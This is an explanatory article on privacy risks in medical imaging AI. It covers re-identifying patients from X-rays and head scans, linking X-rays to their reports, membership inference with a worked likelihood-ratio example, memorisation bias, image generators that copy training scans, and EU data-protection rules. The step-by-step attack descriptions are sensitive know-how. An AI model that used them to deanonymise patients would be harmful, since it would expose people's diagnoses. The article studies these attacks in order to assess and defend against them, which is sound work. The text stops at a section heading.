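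The network did worse on images from another hospital. In CheXpert, the Stanford collection, it wrongly matched 306 of 8,243 pairs of images from different patients. That is 3.7%, or about 3,700 false matches per 100,000 such pairs.

An attacker can narrow the search by using whatever else they know about the patient. Suppose women of about Mrs Marlow's age make up 4% of the archive. Searching only those 4,000 scans would give about 71 false matches, few enough to check by hand in an afternoon. Raising the cut-off above 0.5 would also reduce the number of false matches, but it would lose some true ones.

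Packhäuser and colleagues got much stronger results with a separate network that they trained to rank a whole collection of images by similarity to a given X-ray. In a test set of 25,596 images, the closest match came from the same patient 99.63% of the time. Without further training, the figure was 94.44% on 6,454 CheXpert images and 88.21% on 781 images from a COVID-19 collection.

The gap is partly due to the ranking network using images with 16 times as many pixels. Ranking is also easier because one of the patient's other X-rays only has to score higher than everyone else's, whereas judging pairs needs a fixed cut-off that every pair of X-rays from different patients scores below.

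But a ranking always has a top entry, even when the patient isn't in the collection. Experiments usually avoid this problem. Bajar and colleagues, for example, used only people with repeat scans, so every search had a correct match. An attacker holding Mrs Marlow's X-ray doesn't know whether she is in the archive, and needs a cut-off to tell her from the nearest stranger. Using a cut-off brings back the false matches. Macpherson, Hutchinson and colleagues trained a matcher on X-rays from six British hospitals for *Patient Reidentification from Chest Radiographs* (2023), but did not establish how the cut-off should change with the size of the database.

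### Beyond the chest X-ray

Until recently, each matching program handled one kind of image. The 2022 X-ray method, for instance, ranked the right patient first for only 15% of photographs in one retinal collection. Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a single model for different kinds of image in *Towards All-in-One Medical Image Re-Identification*. It identifies the image type, then adjusts some of its own weights to suit. The table gives its results on collections not used in its training.

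| Images | Patients in the test | Right patient first |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,000 | 91.5% |
| Retinal photographs | 350 | 85.7% |
| Retinal photographs, another collection | 144 | 71.0% |
| Abdominal CT | 70 | 82.7% |
| Abdominal CT, another collection | 56 | 76.8% |
| Brain MRI | 20 | 85.0% |

The percentages are not comparable, because picking one patient from 20 is far easier than picking one from 1,000. The X-ray result is therefore the most impressive. The brain result is also interesting, because the model had never trained on brain MRI.

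The model could also match a patient's X-ray to their CT scan. On a private collection from 1,814 patients with respiratory disease, it found the right CT scan 87.28% of the time, and 94.38% after training on pairs of X-rays and CT scans. So an attacker who holds only an old X-ray might find a much more detailed scan. Tian and colleagues also propose that hospitals with badly filed archives use the model to find a patient's earlier images. Adding five such images raised the accuracy of a diagnosis program from 77.34% to 80.12%.

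An attacker may be able to trace a patient without the scans, using only embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained model produces from an image. Some developers share embeddings instead of scans in the hope that they reveal less. Bajar and colleagues tested five publicly available models on two collections of brain MRI, one with 150 people and the other with 523 scans from 69 people. With the most revealing models, the closest embedding belonged to the same person up to 99% of the time in the 69-person collection and over 90% of the time in the 150-person collection. None of the models was trained to tell people apart. The 69-person collection averages more than seven scans per person, so each search has several right answers, but a random pick would still succeed only about once in 80 tries.

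### Joining an X-ray to its report

A hospital might publish its X-rays but withhold the reports because they reveal more about the patient. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could match the X-rays to their reports. Their study, now called *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, uses models trained on images and text. Such a model gives an X-ray and its report similar lists of numbers, so an attacker can rank reports by how well each one fits a given X-ray.

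In the first version, from June 2026, the strongest model was BioViL-T, which specialises in chest X-rays. It ranked the right report first among 10,000 candidates for 0.496% of the images, or about 1 in 200, which is about 50 times better than chance.

The later version adds an attacker who is choosier. Suppose the published X-rays come with the patient's sex, a five-year age band and the view, and the attacker knows the same facts about each report. The attack then has four steps:

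1. For each X-ray, discard the reports whose sex, age band or view don't match.
2. Rank the remaining reports with the model.
3. Calculate the margin, which is the best report's score minus the runner-up's.
4. Keep only the X-rays with the largest margins and ignore the rest.

If the attacker keeps k X-rays, success is measured by the share of them whose top-ranked report is the right one. The table shows this share for k = 100 with MedSigLIP-448, the most successful model in this version, on ReXGradient-160K, a collection from 70 institutions.

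| What the attacker uses | Correct among the 100 |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 2.0% |
| Sex, age band and view alone | 25.0% |
| Both | 67.7% |
| Both, plus the year of the X-ray | 99.1% |
| Both, with errors in 5% of each attribute | 41.3% |
| Both, with the right report missing for a quarter of X-rays | 56.0% |
| Both, searching the reports of all 123,100 studies | 37.2% |

The 67.7% is close to a best case because it covers only 100 of roughly 25,700 X-rays, and the other two datasets gave weaker results. When the attacker kept 1,000 X-rays, 28.7% of the matches were correct on ReXGradient, 14.9% on the Boston collection and 6.4% on Stanford's. Adding the year works so well because it leaves a median of 24 candidate reports, which also makes a random guess much more likely to be right. The margin was no better than chance at identifying X-rays whose report was missing from the pile.

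This attacker must already have the reports, with ages and sexes attached, and so already has most of the sensitive information. A more plausible case is a researcher who has approved access to a hospital's reports and then downloads its X-rays from somewhere else. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

The June version also proposed a defence. The team retrained only the final layers of BioViL-T, which bring images and text together, using differential privacy at ε = 0.34. The rate at which the correct report ranked first among 10,000 candidates fell by 61.8%, from 0.496% to 0.190%. The model's average AUROC for 14 labels, such as pneumonia, fell only from 79.63% to 79.43%.

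That looked like an easy fix, but the result has not held up. In the later version, the team reports that the retraining methods it tested on BioViL-T do not reduce linkage below the public model's level, so the 61.8% is poor evidence for the defence. The original BioViL-T is also already available to download, and an attacker would use that instead. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent a model from matching an X-ray to a report that describes the same enlarged heart.

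### Removing the face from a head scan

Nikolov and colleagues note that OpenNeuro and the Human Connectome Project, which share brain scans, require faces to be removed from structural MRI scans. Face-removal software can strip away everything except the brain, cut off or blur the face, or replace it with an average one.

Removing the face from a head scan may not be enough to prevent identification. Vanderbilt University's *Pitfalls of defacing whole head MRI* (2025) describes an attack using diffusion models, the kind of AI behind many image generators. The researchers trained the models to fill in missing faces using scans of 180 people, then tested them on 484 others. The rebuilt faces were closer to the real ones than an average face was, though they might still not be close enough for recognition software to identify the patient. The researchers advise publishing only the brain, together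 with measurements of the face and skull taken before they are removed.

Replacing the face seems to work better. In *Red Teaming mri_reface*, a similar attack had much less success against mri_reface, a tool that blends an average face into the scan, partly because the attacker can't easily see where the replacement begins.

None of these methods hides the brain, which is also distinctive. Bajar and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment with four face-removal methods, in which comparing brain features still matched 66% to 73% of the subjects. Removing the face makes re-identification harder, because an attacker needs another scan of the patient's brain instead of a photo of their face. It doesn't prevent someone from linking scans of the same patient from two hospitals.

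Removing faces from scans can also make medical AI less accurate. *Facial De-Identification Software Can Ruin Medical AI Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026), published on 5 December 2026, warned that hospitals were damaging AI tools this way. The article is based on *Balancing privacy and performance*, a study published in August by Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026). The researchers took 200 MRI scans of patients with excess fluid in the brain, 200 MRI scans of brain tumour patients and 200 emergency CT scans. They ran each scan through QuickShear and PyDeface, which remove the face, and mri_reface, which replaces it. Then they gave the results to existing AI programs.

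| | Unaltered | mri_reface | PyDeface | QuickShear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with the face still visible | | 0% | 5–10% | 14–19% |
| Scans with brain or other anatomy damaged | | 0% | 3–4% | 5–8% |
| Overlap with an expert's outline of the brain's fluid spaces (1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Correct answers about brain tumours | 55.9% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 50.3% |
| Doctors' rating of AI-written CT reports (1 to 6) | 4.75 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.16 |

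The outlines come from a program called SLANT, and the tumour answers are for image slices that radiologists picked. QuickShear often left the face in and sometimes cut into the brain.

Yesil recommends face replacement because its results stayed within 3% to 5% of those for unaltered scans, but doesn't mention that the doctors' ratings halved. The automatic scores for the same reports hardly changed, perhaps because they count shared words, and a report that misses a bleed can still share most of its words with the correct one. The three doctors differed a lot, rating the mri_reface reports 3.10, 1.63 and 2.33. One gave every report from an unaltered scan a 5. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, although all three rated the reports from altered scans lower.

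Some of the damage probably occurs because the AI programs were not trained on scans with faces removed. Wang and colleagues used the outlining software without retraining it, and they advise developers to train models on scans that have already been through face removal. Edenmed's *Pixel tampering* describes a 2024 competition that did roughly this, in which entrants trained models to predict age from head CT scans with redacted faces. The organisers say their redaction tool preserves performance.

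Wang and colleagues also judged privacy only by eye. Their 100% success rate for mri_reface means a reviewer could see no original features, and they acknowledge that this can't rule out re-identification.

### Changing the anatomy but keeping the disease

A chest X-ray with the ribs removed can't be used to look for a fracture, so researchers have built software that changes the image just enough to disrupt a matching program. Packhäuser (2025) describes two methods in a thesis, *Deep Learning-based Re-identification and Anonymization of Chest Radiographs*. One, PriCheXy-Net, warps the image slightly, which lowered a matching program's AUROC from 81.8% to 57.7%, where 50% is chance. The other generates entirely new X-rays showing a chosen disease. A diagnostic model trained on them scored 3.5 points lower than one trained on real images.

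Others work on a compressed code of the image. Li, Ayache and Delingette (2025), in *Generative Medical Image Anonymization Based on Latent Code Projection and Optimization*, adjust the code for each X-ray to obscure the patient's identity while keeping signs of disease, then turn it back into an image. *Hide Identity, Preserve Pathology* (Akhter, Dosi and colleagues, 2026) reports a generator that reduced matching to 47%, with disease detection at 78%. Tian and colleagues also trained a model to remove identity. On chest X-rays, their own matcher's success fell from 91.49% to 21.23%, while disease classification fell only from 81.24% to 80.67%.

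Results like these can mislead if the attacker doesn't adapt to the anonymisation. A matcher trained on ordinary X-rays may fail on altered ones simply because they look unfamiliar, and someone who downloads the altered collection can train a new matcher on it. Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026) tested this kind of attack in *LAPIS*. They ran each anonymiser on one group of patients, trained three matchers on the output, and tested the matchers on other patients. Their own method, also called LAPIS, learns which part of the code carries identity and replaces it with a blend of the same part from two other patients.

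The table gives the best result any matcher achieved. "Rebuilt only" means the software compressed and restored the X-ray without trying to hide anything.

| X-rays released | Matching to another X-ray of the patient | Matching to its own original | Disease detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 99.9 | 81.2 |
| Rebuilt only | 96.1 | 98.3 | 79.8 |
| PriCheXy-Net | 82.6 | 78.4 | 76.8 |
| Method based on Li and colleagues' | 86.9 | 90.4 | 77.9 |
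| LAPIS | 79.1 | 86.8 | 78.6 |

All figures are AUROC percentages. PriCheXy-Net protects much less here than in its original evaluation, where it scored 57.7%. Paul and colleagues attribute the difference to their task of matching X-rays from separate visits, but the figure for matching an image to its own original is also well above 57.7%. No method in the table comes near 50%, which is chance level.

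The reported performance loss from LAPIS is 1.2 points compared with the rebuilt images, but it is 2.6 points compared with the originals, which a developer would otherwise use. The loss also varies by condition. Detection of emphysema fell by 3.4 points, probably because emphysema appears as a faint change in texture, which the software alters. A team building an emphysema model would do better to apply for access to the original images.

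Only patients with several images in a collection can have those images linked to each other, and these patients, who most need protection, are often the sickest. In ChestX-ray14, patients with repeat X-rays had a finding in 50.0% of their images, compared with 26.7% for patients with a single X-ray.

### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would search a realistic population that doesn't include most of the people the attacker looks for. A matcher searching a million strangers' X-rays would need a false-match rate of no more than one in a million to expect at most one false match. The rate in the 2022 experiment was 17,800 times higher. A stricter cut-off would lower it, but a test with 50,000 different-patient pairs is too small to show by how much. Even with no false matches, such a test would show only that the rate was probably below one in 17,000.

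The strangers should also come from the same scanners as the patients, because a matcher can detect differences between scanners. When Paul and colleagues compared only X-rays taken in similar ways, matching on the rebuilt images fell from 96.1% to 92.1%. The equivalent test for head scans would search a large set of public photographs, using face-recognition software trained on scans whose faces had been removed or replaced.

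Every experiment above gives the attacker a suitable scan, photograph or report to begin with. Evidence is also missing on how often such material leaks with a name on it, and how often the same person is in a public dataset. A hospital would learn more about the risk to its patients from these two rates than from a small improvement in matching accuracy.

A national health service could run the population test without publishing anything. It already knows which scans belong to whom. Its staff could de-identify a sample in the usual way, give it to a team of attackers inside a secure processing environment, and count how many scans the team matched to the right patient and how many to the wrong person.

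## What does a trained model reveal about its training patients, and can it harm them?

Many training images never leave the hospital or company that holds them, so outsiders see only the finished model. A diagnostic model returns probabilities, such as an 88% chance of emphysema, not X-rays. But its predictions are usually slightly more confident for images it trained on than for new ones. An attacker can use that difference to work out whether a particular patient's image was in the training set. This is called membership inference, and research environments run the same test on models before releasing them.

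### How the attack works

Shokri and colleagues formalised the attack in 2017, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026). They trained substitute models on their own data, recorded how confident those models were about records inside and outside the training data, and then trained a program to tell the two kinds of record apart. In 2018 Yeom and colleagues linked the risk to overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. Carlini and colleagues published the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) in 2022, and *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes it as the main benchmark for newer attacks.

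Suppose an attacker has an X-ray of Mrs Marlow that shows emphysema, and wants to know whether a hospital trained its model on it. LiRA has five steps:

1. The attacker gathers similar X-rays, perhaps from a public collection, and trains 100 comparison models. Fifty of them also train on Mrs Marlow's X-ray.
2. The attacker shows her X-ray to all 100 models and notes the probability p that each gives for emphysema, the correct answer.
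3. The attacker converts each probability to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). This stretches out values near 0 and 1, so that each group of fifty roughly follows a bell curve.
4. For each group, the attacker calculates the average and the spread.
5. The attacker shows the X-ray to the hospital's model, converts its answer in the same way, and calculates how much likelier that answer is if the model trained on her X-ray than if it didn't.

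Here is an invented example. The models that trained on her X-ray give emphysema a probability of about 90% (φ = 2.2), the others give about 60% (φ = 0.4), and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. The hospital's model answers 88% (φ = 2.0). That is 0.4 standard deviations below the first average and 3.2 above the second, so the likelihood ratio is

e^((3.2² − 0.4²) / 2) = e^5.04 ≈ 154

An attacker who initially thought there was a 1% chance of her being in the training set would now put it at 61%. One who started at 50% would end above 99%. The attacker normally sets a cut-off for the ratio that keeps false alarms rare, for example one in every 1,000 patients who were not in the training set.

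A version of the attack that needs less computation uses only the comparison models trained without Mrs Marlow's X-ray. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes this version, in which the attacker estimates how often such models would be at least as confident as the hospital's model. In the example, that would happen about seven times in 10,000. The attacker can use the same comparison models for every patient of interest.

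The attack fails on many patients. If an X-ray looks like thousands of others, a model gives nearly the same answer whether or not it was trained on that image. With averages of 2.1 and 2.0 instead of 2.2 and 0.4, the same answer from the hospital would give a ratio of 0.98, and the attacker would learn almost nothing. Unusual images have more influence, which developers can't easily remove. Knolle and colleagues cite research by Feldman and Zhang suggesting that models need to memorise rare cases to perform as well as possible on data with many unusual examples.

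### When membership gives away a diagnosis

An attacker who discovers that Mrs Marlow's X-ray helped to train a general chest X-ray model learns little more than that she once had an X-ray. But the training set of a specialised model can amount to a list of people with one disease. Ben Glocker of Imperial College London, who worked on the Nature study described below, gives an example in an article by Ntumba for the college. The model in his example uses routine blood tests to predict whether cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. A blood test alone doesn't show that someone has cancer, but everyone in the training set had it, so finding a person's test there reveals the diagnosis.

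Medical images are different because the disease is often visible. Someone who has a CT scan with an obvious tumour gains nothing by learning that it came from a cancer dataset. Membership reveals more when the scan looks normal, as brain scans of people with depression usually do. Learning that a person's scan helped to train a depression model would suggest a diagnosis that no radiologist could see in the scan, but wouldn't prove it, because such datasets usually include healthy volunteers for comparison.

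### The audit of seven datasets

In a June 2026 Nature paper, Moritz Knolle of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and his colleagues audited models trained on seven medical datasets, which included images, heart tracings and health records. One dataset contained 377,110 chest X-rays and another contained 21,799 heart tracings, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

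Earlier studies had averaged the attack's success over all patients and found it no better than chance. Knolle's team measured the success rate for each patient separately. TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) reports that the attack failed for a large proportion of patients but was right almost every time for some.

Both results can be true of the same model. For example, an attack tested on 10,000 training patients and 10,000 other patients might identify 100 of the training patients with certainty and guess at random about everyone else. It would be right 50.25% of the time, barely better than chance, but those 100 patients would be completely exposed. The universities' summaries don't give the number of exposed patients in the real datasets, which a hospital would need when deciding whether to release a model.

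Patients from under-represented groups were at higher risk. Ntumba says these groups could be defined by disease, demographic characteristics or how the hospital collected the data. Knolle told Physics World that under-represented minority groups tended to make up a disproportionate share of the 1% of patients at greatest risk. This is probably because the model has few similar patients to learn from, so its answers depend more on each one.

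If developers add 50 patients from a minority group, the model may work better for that group, but those 50 people may be easier to detect than anyone else in the dataset. Knolle fears that patients will become less willing to share their data, which would leave even fewer minority patients in the training sets.

Larger and more complex models also put more patients at high risk. The researchers, including Georg Kaissis, a senior author, recommend checking the risk for each patient before releasing a model, controlling who can use it, and training with differential privacy. In Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' comparison of chest X-ray models, the best strictly protected models scored five points lower than unprotected ones, so Kaissis was too optimistic, at least for chest X-rays, when he told TUM that differential privacy doesn't affect the model's calculations.

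A hospital that runs one attack and finds nothing should also be cautious. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Baracaldo and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between attack methods, and even between runs of the same method. It proposes combining several attacks, which would give a more complete picture than a single test.

### When a training patient comes back

In September 2026 the same group described a possible harm that, unlike a membership attack, needs no attacker. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle and colleagues tested what happens when a model assesses a patient whose earlier records helped to train it. Such overlap is common because hospitals want models that suit their own patients. Germany's breast screening programme uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the same programme, and the EU's AI Act requires training data to reflect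 the setting where a high-risk system will work.

The concern comes from the X-ray matching experiments, which showed that a person's images stay recognisable for years. Suppose Mrs Marlow's earlier X-rays had no sign of a collapsed lung, and the model was trained on them with that label. When she returns with a collapsed lung, her ribs and heart still look much as they did. The model may partly respond to that resemblance and give a lower probability of a collapsed lung than it should.

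Knolle and colleagues used four datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 357,522 | 61,868 |
| Heart tracings, first hospital | 799,981 | 161,332 |
| Heart tracings, second hospital | 10,457,413 | 1,802,104 |
| Emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 |

They split each returning patient's records by date, using the earlier ones for training and the later ones for testing. Where possible, they chose a date that left at least one newly recorded condition in the later records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients, so each patient was in the training data of 100 models and not the other 100. Since the models were otherwise alike, any consistent difference between the two groups' answers about a patient's later record had to come from that patient's earlier data.

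The team compared the two groups of answers with a statistical test and corrected for the many comparisons. All four datasets contained later records with significantly different predictions. When the researchers divided the models at random, they found none. Most of the differences were small, but some exceeded 70 percentage points in the predicted probability of a condition. The effect became rarer and weaker with time, though in the largest dataset it still appeared in some tracings taken more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

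The type of model mattered a great deal. On the emergency department records, the team compared three types that predicted outcomes such as hospital admission:

| Model | Later records affected | Training records affected | Largest change on a later record | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 2.25% | 93.53% | 16.7 points | 83.39 |
| Neural network | 0.12% | 3.61% | 10.2 points | 83.37 |
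| Logistic regression, a simple statistical formula | 0.04% | 0.77% | 1.2 points | 82.50 |

The neural network was as accurate as the random forest but affected about one-eighteenth as many later records. A developer can therefore sometimes reduce memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy by choosing a different kind of model, at least for tables of clinical data. For images, developers have fewer alternatives to neural networks.

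### Missed diagnoses and inflated accuracy

Knolle and colleagues then estimated what the changes would mean for diagnosis by setting a cut-off for each condition and counting how often each group of models got the later records right. When patients returned with a new condition, the models that had trained on their earlier data missed it significantly more often than the others. When patients' health had not changed, the same models were significantly better at both finding disease and ruling it out.

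A hospital that tests a model mostly on returning patients may therefore overestimate its accuracy. Most of these patients return with the same conditions as before, and memorisation helps in those cases. Knolle and colleagues warn that a clinical trial could reach the wrong conclusion in the same way unless it analyses new conditions separately.

The researchers simulated the harm and did not observe doctors using the models. A radiologist might notice a collapsed lung whatever the software reported. The researchers also compared diagnoses only for later records whose predictions had changed significantly, and they chose the split dates to find more new conditions than usual. They describe the number of missed diagnoses as modest and say their estimates show the effect's existence and direction, but not how often it would occur in a clinic. They didn't study mammograms, so the size of the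 effect in breast screening is unknown.

The obvious remedy is to have a radiologist or a different model assess the people who helped to train the model, but the hospital has to know who they are. If the developer received anonymised images and nobody kept the table linking codes to patients, there is no simple way to find out. The hospital could run a membership attack on every returning patient, but that is expensive and might miss some contributors. A list of contributors would solve the problem but would itself be sensitive, particularly for a model trained only on people with one disease.

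A hospital that keeps the table secure could check it automatically each time a patient returns, without giving it to the developer. Supporters of complete anonymisation rarely mention this advantage of pseudonymised data. The check would stop being useful if the training set included nearly everyone in the country, because hardly anyone would be left to use the model on.

Differential privacy might prevent the bias without excluding anyone. Knolle and colleagues tested this only on heart tracings, using models with 1.9 million weights instead of 14 million to save computing time. When they protected each tracing separately, they found significant changes in a substantial share of later tracings, even at the strict setting of ε = 1. When they protected each patient instead, no later record in the smaller collection of tracings changed at ε = 1, 10 or 100, and only two changed at ε = 1,000.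 In the larger collection, none changed at any setting.

The result at ε = 1,000 is encouraging but doesn't follow from the mathematical guarantee, which rules out almost nothing at that level. The team protected patients crudely, by keeping only each patient's latest tracing, which discarded about 70% of the training records. Some of the loss in accuracy therefore came from having less data, and a better method might lose less. The approach still needs to be tested separately on chest X-rays.

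### Image generators that copy their training scans

A diagnostic model reveals a patient through small changes in the probabilities it outputs, whereas an image generator can reproduce the patient's scan. Hospitals are interested in generators because synthetic images might replace real ones in teaching and research. But if a generator copies a real scan, publishing its output publishes the patient's scan, possibly without anyone noticing.

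*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) summarises evidence that image generators can memorise patient scans. Dar and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step, on CT, MRI and X-ray images and found that they had memorised about 37% of the patient scans. Akbar and colleagues (2023) found that diffusion models were more likely than an older kind of generator to memorise brain MRI scans and chest X-rays, particularly when the dataset was small.

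How much image generators copy their training images varies with the size of the training set. In a study cited by *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025), generators leaked 59% of a small set of angiography images, which show blood vessels, and 33% of a larger set of knee MRI scans. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained diffusion models on several collections of small medical images and generated 50,000 images from each. With the smaller collections, the models reproduced training images instead of creating new ones.

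These percentages are inexact and not directly comparable, because each team decides how similar two images must be to count as copies. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* acknowledges that there is no standard for this. It also reports that the tumours in its synthetic images resembled the training examples more closely than the healthy parts of the brain did. A tumour with an unusual shape and position is easier for a model to memorise and more likely to identify the patient.

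Developers can reduce copying by using a smaller generator. *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Synthetic Brain MRI in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a generator that was trained on only 4,080 brain MRI slices and kept compact for this reason. Developers can also test a generator with a membership attack. The usual method adds noise to an image, has the generator remove it, and measures how close the result is to the original, since generators tend to restore training images more accurately. But some images are easier to restore whether or not they were used in training. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack that corrects for this by focusing on particular levels of detail in the image.

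An audit must also measure the risk per patient. The one in *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) tested whether the generator had trained on an individual slice. A patient's scan may consist of hundreds of slices, and someone trying to find out whether the patient was in the dataset can test them all, so a low risk per slice could add up to a high risk per patient.

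### Screening synthetic eye photographs

A hospital can also check each synthetic image before releasing it. Uschmann, Spreckelsen and Festag (2026), in *Ensuring data protection for eye images*, built a system to do this for photographs of the eye, which can identify people because they show the iris. They adapted the generator Stable Diffusion using 2,000 photographs from a public collection showing 704 university students, and produced 2,000 synthetic eye images.

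Their check compares each synthetic eye with real photographs of all the students. An eye that is close to one photograph and far from the others might be a copy of that student's, while one that is about equally close to many can't be traced to any one of them. The team required the 60th closest photograph to be no more than 17% further away than the closest.

The check rejected 1,348 of the 2,000 synthetic eye images, with rejection rates ranging from 24% to 94% depending on the settings used to generate them. The rejected images were more realistic by a standard measure, so the check removes many of the most useful ones. The hospital can generate more to replace them, but this wastes computing power.

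Uschmann and colleagues report a detection rate above 97%, but they measured it on real photographs that they had rotated, flipped or cropped, which the check should obviously recognise. The figure doesn't show that the check catches 97% of synthetic eyes that reveal someone's iris. The software that calculates the distances was trained on everyday photographs and mainly compares large patterns, but it is the fine texture of the iris that identifies a person. A better test would be to run iris-recognition software on the 652 accepted images and see whether it matches any of them to a student.

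The system offers no mathematical guarantee, and the adapted generator has to stay inside the hospital because it could still produce the rejected images. The photographs came from students at a single site, not from patients with eye diseases. Uncommon diseases could be a serious problem for this method. If only five people in the dataset have a certain iris tumour, a realistic picture of it may never have 60 close neighbours, so the check would tend to reject the pictures a teacher needs most.

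### When the law counts a model as anonymous

If a trained model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the images. The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) about this in 2024. The EDPB replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators must decide case by case. A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous just because it consists of numbers.

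A model counts as anonymous only if the risk of it revealing personal data about anyone in its training data is insignificant. This covers both data extracted from the model itself and data obtained by using it, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators apply the GDPR's usual test of reasonably likely means, so they may reach different conclusions about a model that anyone can download and one that only a hospital's staff can use.

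The opinion lists evidence that a developer could present, such as the choice of training data, differential privacy, and the results of membership inference and other attacks. Passing a test shows only that the model resisted the attack tested. A developer who can't document effective measures may breach the GDPR's accountability rule.

The "every person" requirement is hard to reconcile with the Nature study. An average attack success of 50% would not satisfy it if the attack identified a few patients with near certainty. The EDPB's newer draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), makes this more explicit by treating a technique as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. The draft was open for public comment until 30 October and has not replaced the opinion.

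The draft adds that the attacker must be confident enough in the result to treat that person differently. In its example, someone correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which of the inferred salaries is right, so the inference doesn't count. A likelihood ratio attack is different, because the attacker can use the ratio to tell which patients' results to be confident in.

The guidelines also propose a test that closely resembles the experiments above. It compares what someone could infer from a result produced with a person's record and from one produced without it. If the inference is possible only with the record, the result relates to that person. Inferences from general patterns are acceptable. For example, if a bank learns from anonymous data that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay loans, and applies this to a new customer, the original data can still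 be anonymous.

Memorisation bias is harder to classify. A returning patient's result may depend on her earlier records, and a missed diagnosis would affect her. But the doctor already knows who she is and sees only a probability, and nobody could work out from that what the earlier records contained. The opinion doesn't mention this situation. A regulator could reasonably argue that the output relates to her, but that would be a new use of the test.

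The case for treating a generator as anonymous is much weaker if it reproduces a recognisable scan of a training patient. Whether anyone could then connect the scan to the patient depends on the linkage risks described earlier.

The opinion covers only models trained on personal data. After the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling, a developer could argue that its coded X-rays aren't personal data, so the opinion doesn't apply to its model. This argument is weaker if the developer publishes the model, because the model may reach people who can identify a patient, such as someone who has that patient's X-ray.

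A hospital that buys a model containing personal data should check that the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is now truly anonymous, earlier unlawful training should not make it unlawful to use. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim anonymity, and regulators have good reason to ask for proof of it for each patient.

### How realistic is the attacker?

Kaissis lists three things an attacker needs: access to the model, a record of the person in question, and computers to train comparison models on similar data. Critics of the research have their best argument against the second requirement because, as with image matching, someone who already has Mrs Marlow's X-ray could simply have a doctor read it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) makes a similar point about health records, saying that detecting membership doesn't by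 itself indicate a privacy risk and that an attack that works with very little information about the patient would be much more worrying.

Membership matters most for disease-specific models, because knowing that a patient was in the training set reveals something that her record may not. Memorisation bias also suggests that an attacker might not need the exact training image. If a patient's old data change the model's answers about her new X-ray, an attacker could use the new X-ray to find out that she was in the training set. But the bias affected far fewer later records than training records, so this attack would usually fail.

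Computing power is not much of an obstacle to an attacker. Training the 200 models for the largest dataset took Knolle and colleagues 1,069 hours on a single high-end processor, which would cost about $2,100 to rent at $2 an hour. The 200 chest X-ray models took no more than 612 hours. The attacker also needs similar training data, which public X-ray collections provide. A hospital can make the attack harder by having the model return only a label, but not once the model's weights are public.

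The attacker's motives are less clear. Knolle gave TUM the hypothetical example of a former cancer patient who applies for private supplementary insurance years later and pays more because someone has discovered that her data was used to train a tumour model. An insurer would have to obtain her records and attack the model, or buy the results from someone who had, and hide this from regulators. In many cases it could ask her about her medical history instead. A stolen hospital database would also reveal her cancer directly.

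European regulators don't think it's enough that nobody has a motive to attack a model. The EDPB warns that motives are hard to prove and can change, and that people can be identified by accident. It assumes that people generally obey the law unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't, but it doesn't consider a contract that forbids attacks enough by itself. These rules make sense for a model that anyone can download and keep for decades. There is less reason to worry about a general chest X-ray model on a hospital's own server, where the staff who could attack it can usually look up the patient's records anyway.

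The case for caution is therefore strongest for published models trained on people with one sensitive disease and for generators trained on small collections. Memorisation bias is a separate concern because it could affect patients even if nobody attacked the model.

### Testing models that hospitals already use

Developers could settle much of the dispute about attacks by auditing models before release and publishing the number of exposed patients. A useful report would give the share of patients an attack identifies at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as one in 1,000, with separate results for small groups. It would also cover attacks that use an image of the patient that isn't in the training set, since an outsider is more likely to have one of those. If attacks work only with the exact training image, a general model poses little risk to most patients.

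A screening programme could test for memorisation bias without changing anyone's care. It would randomly split the women in its archive into two halves and train one model on each. When a woman returned, both models would assess her new mammogram while radiologists read it as usual. Only one model would have trained on her earlier images, so each woman would serve as her own control.

The programme would then look at the new cancers that one model caught and the other missed. If memorisation had no effect, each kind of model would miss about half of them. If there were 100 such cancers, and the models trained on the woman's images missed 60 while the others missed 40, that would be just about enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The programme would need to keep each woman linked to her training images throughout the experiment. It would also have to wait for cancers that both the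 models and the radiologists had missed to show up later.

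## Should age, sex, race and income be kept with the images?

Membership attacks work best on patients from under-represented groups, who are also the patients for whom developers most need to check that a model works. Keeping demographic metadata with the images allows that check but may make the same patients easier to identify. Public image collections rarely record income, so researchers usually use health insurance as a rough substitute. In the United States, Medicaid covers people on low incomes and Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

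### The argument for dropping them

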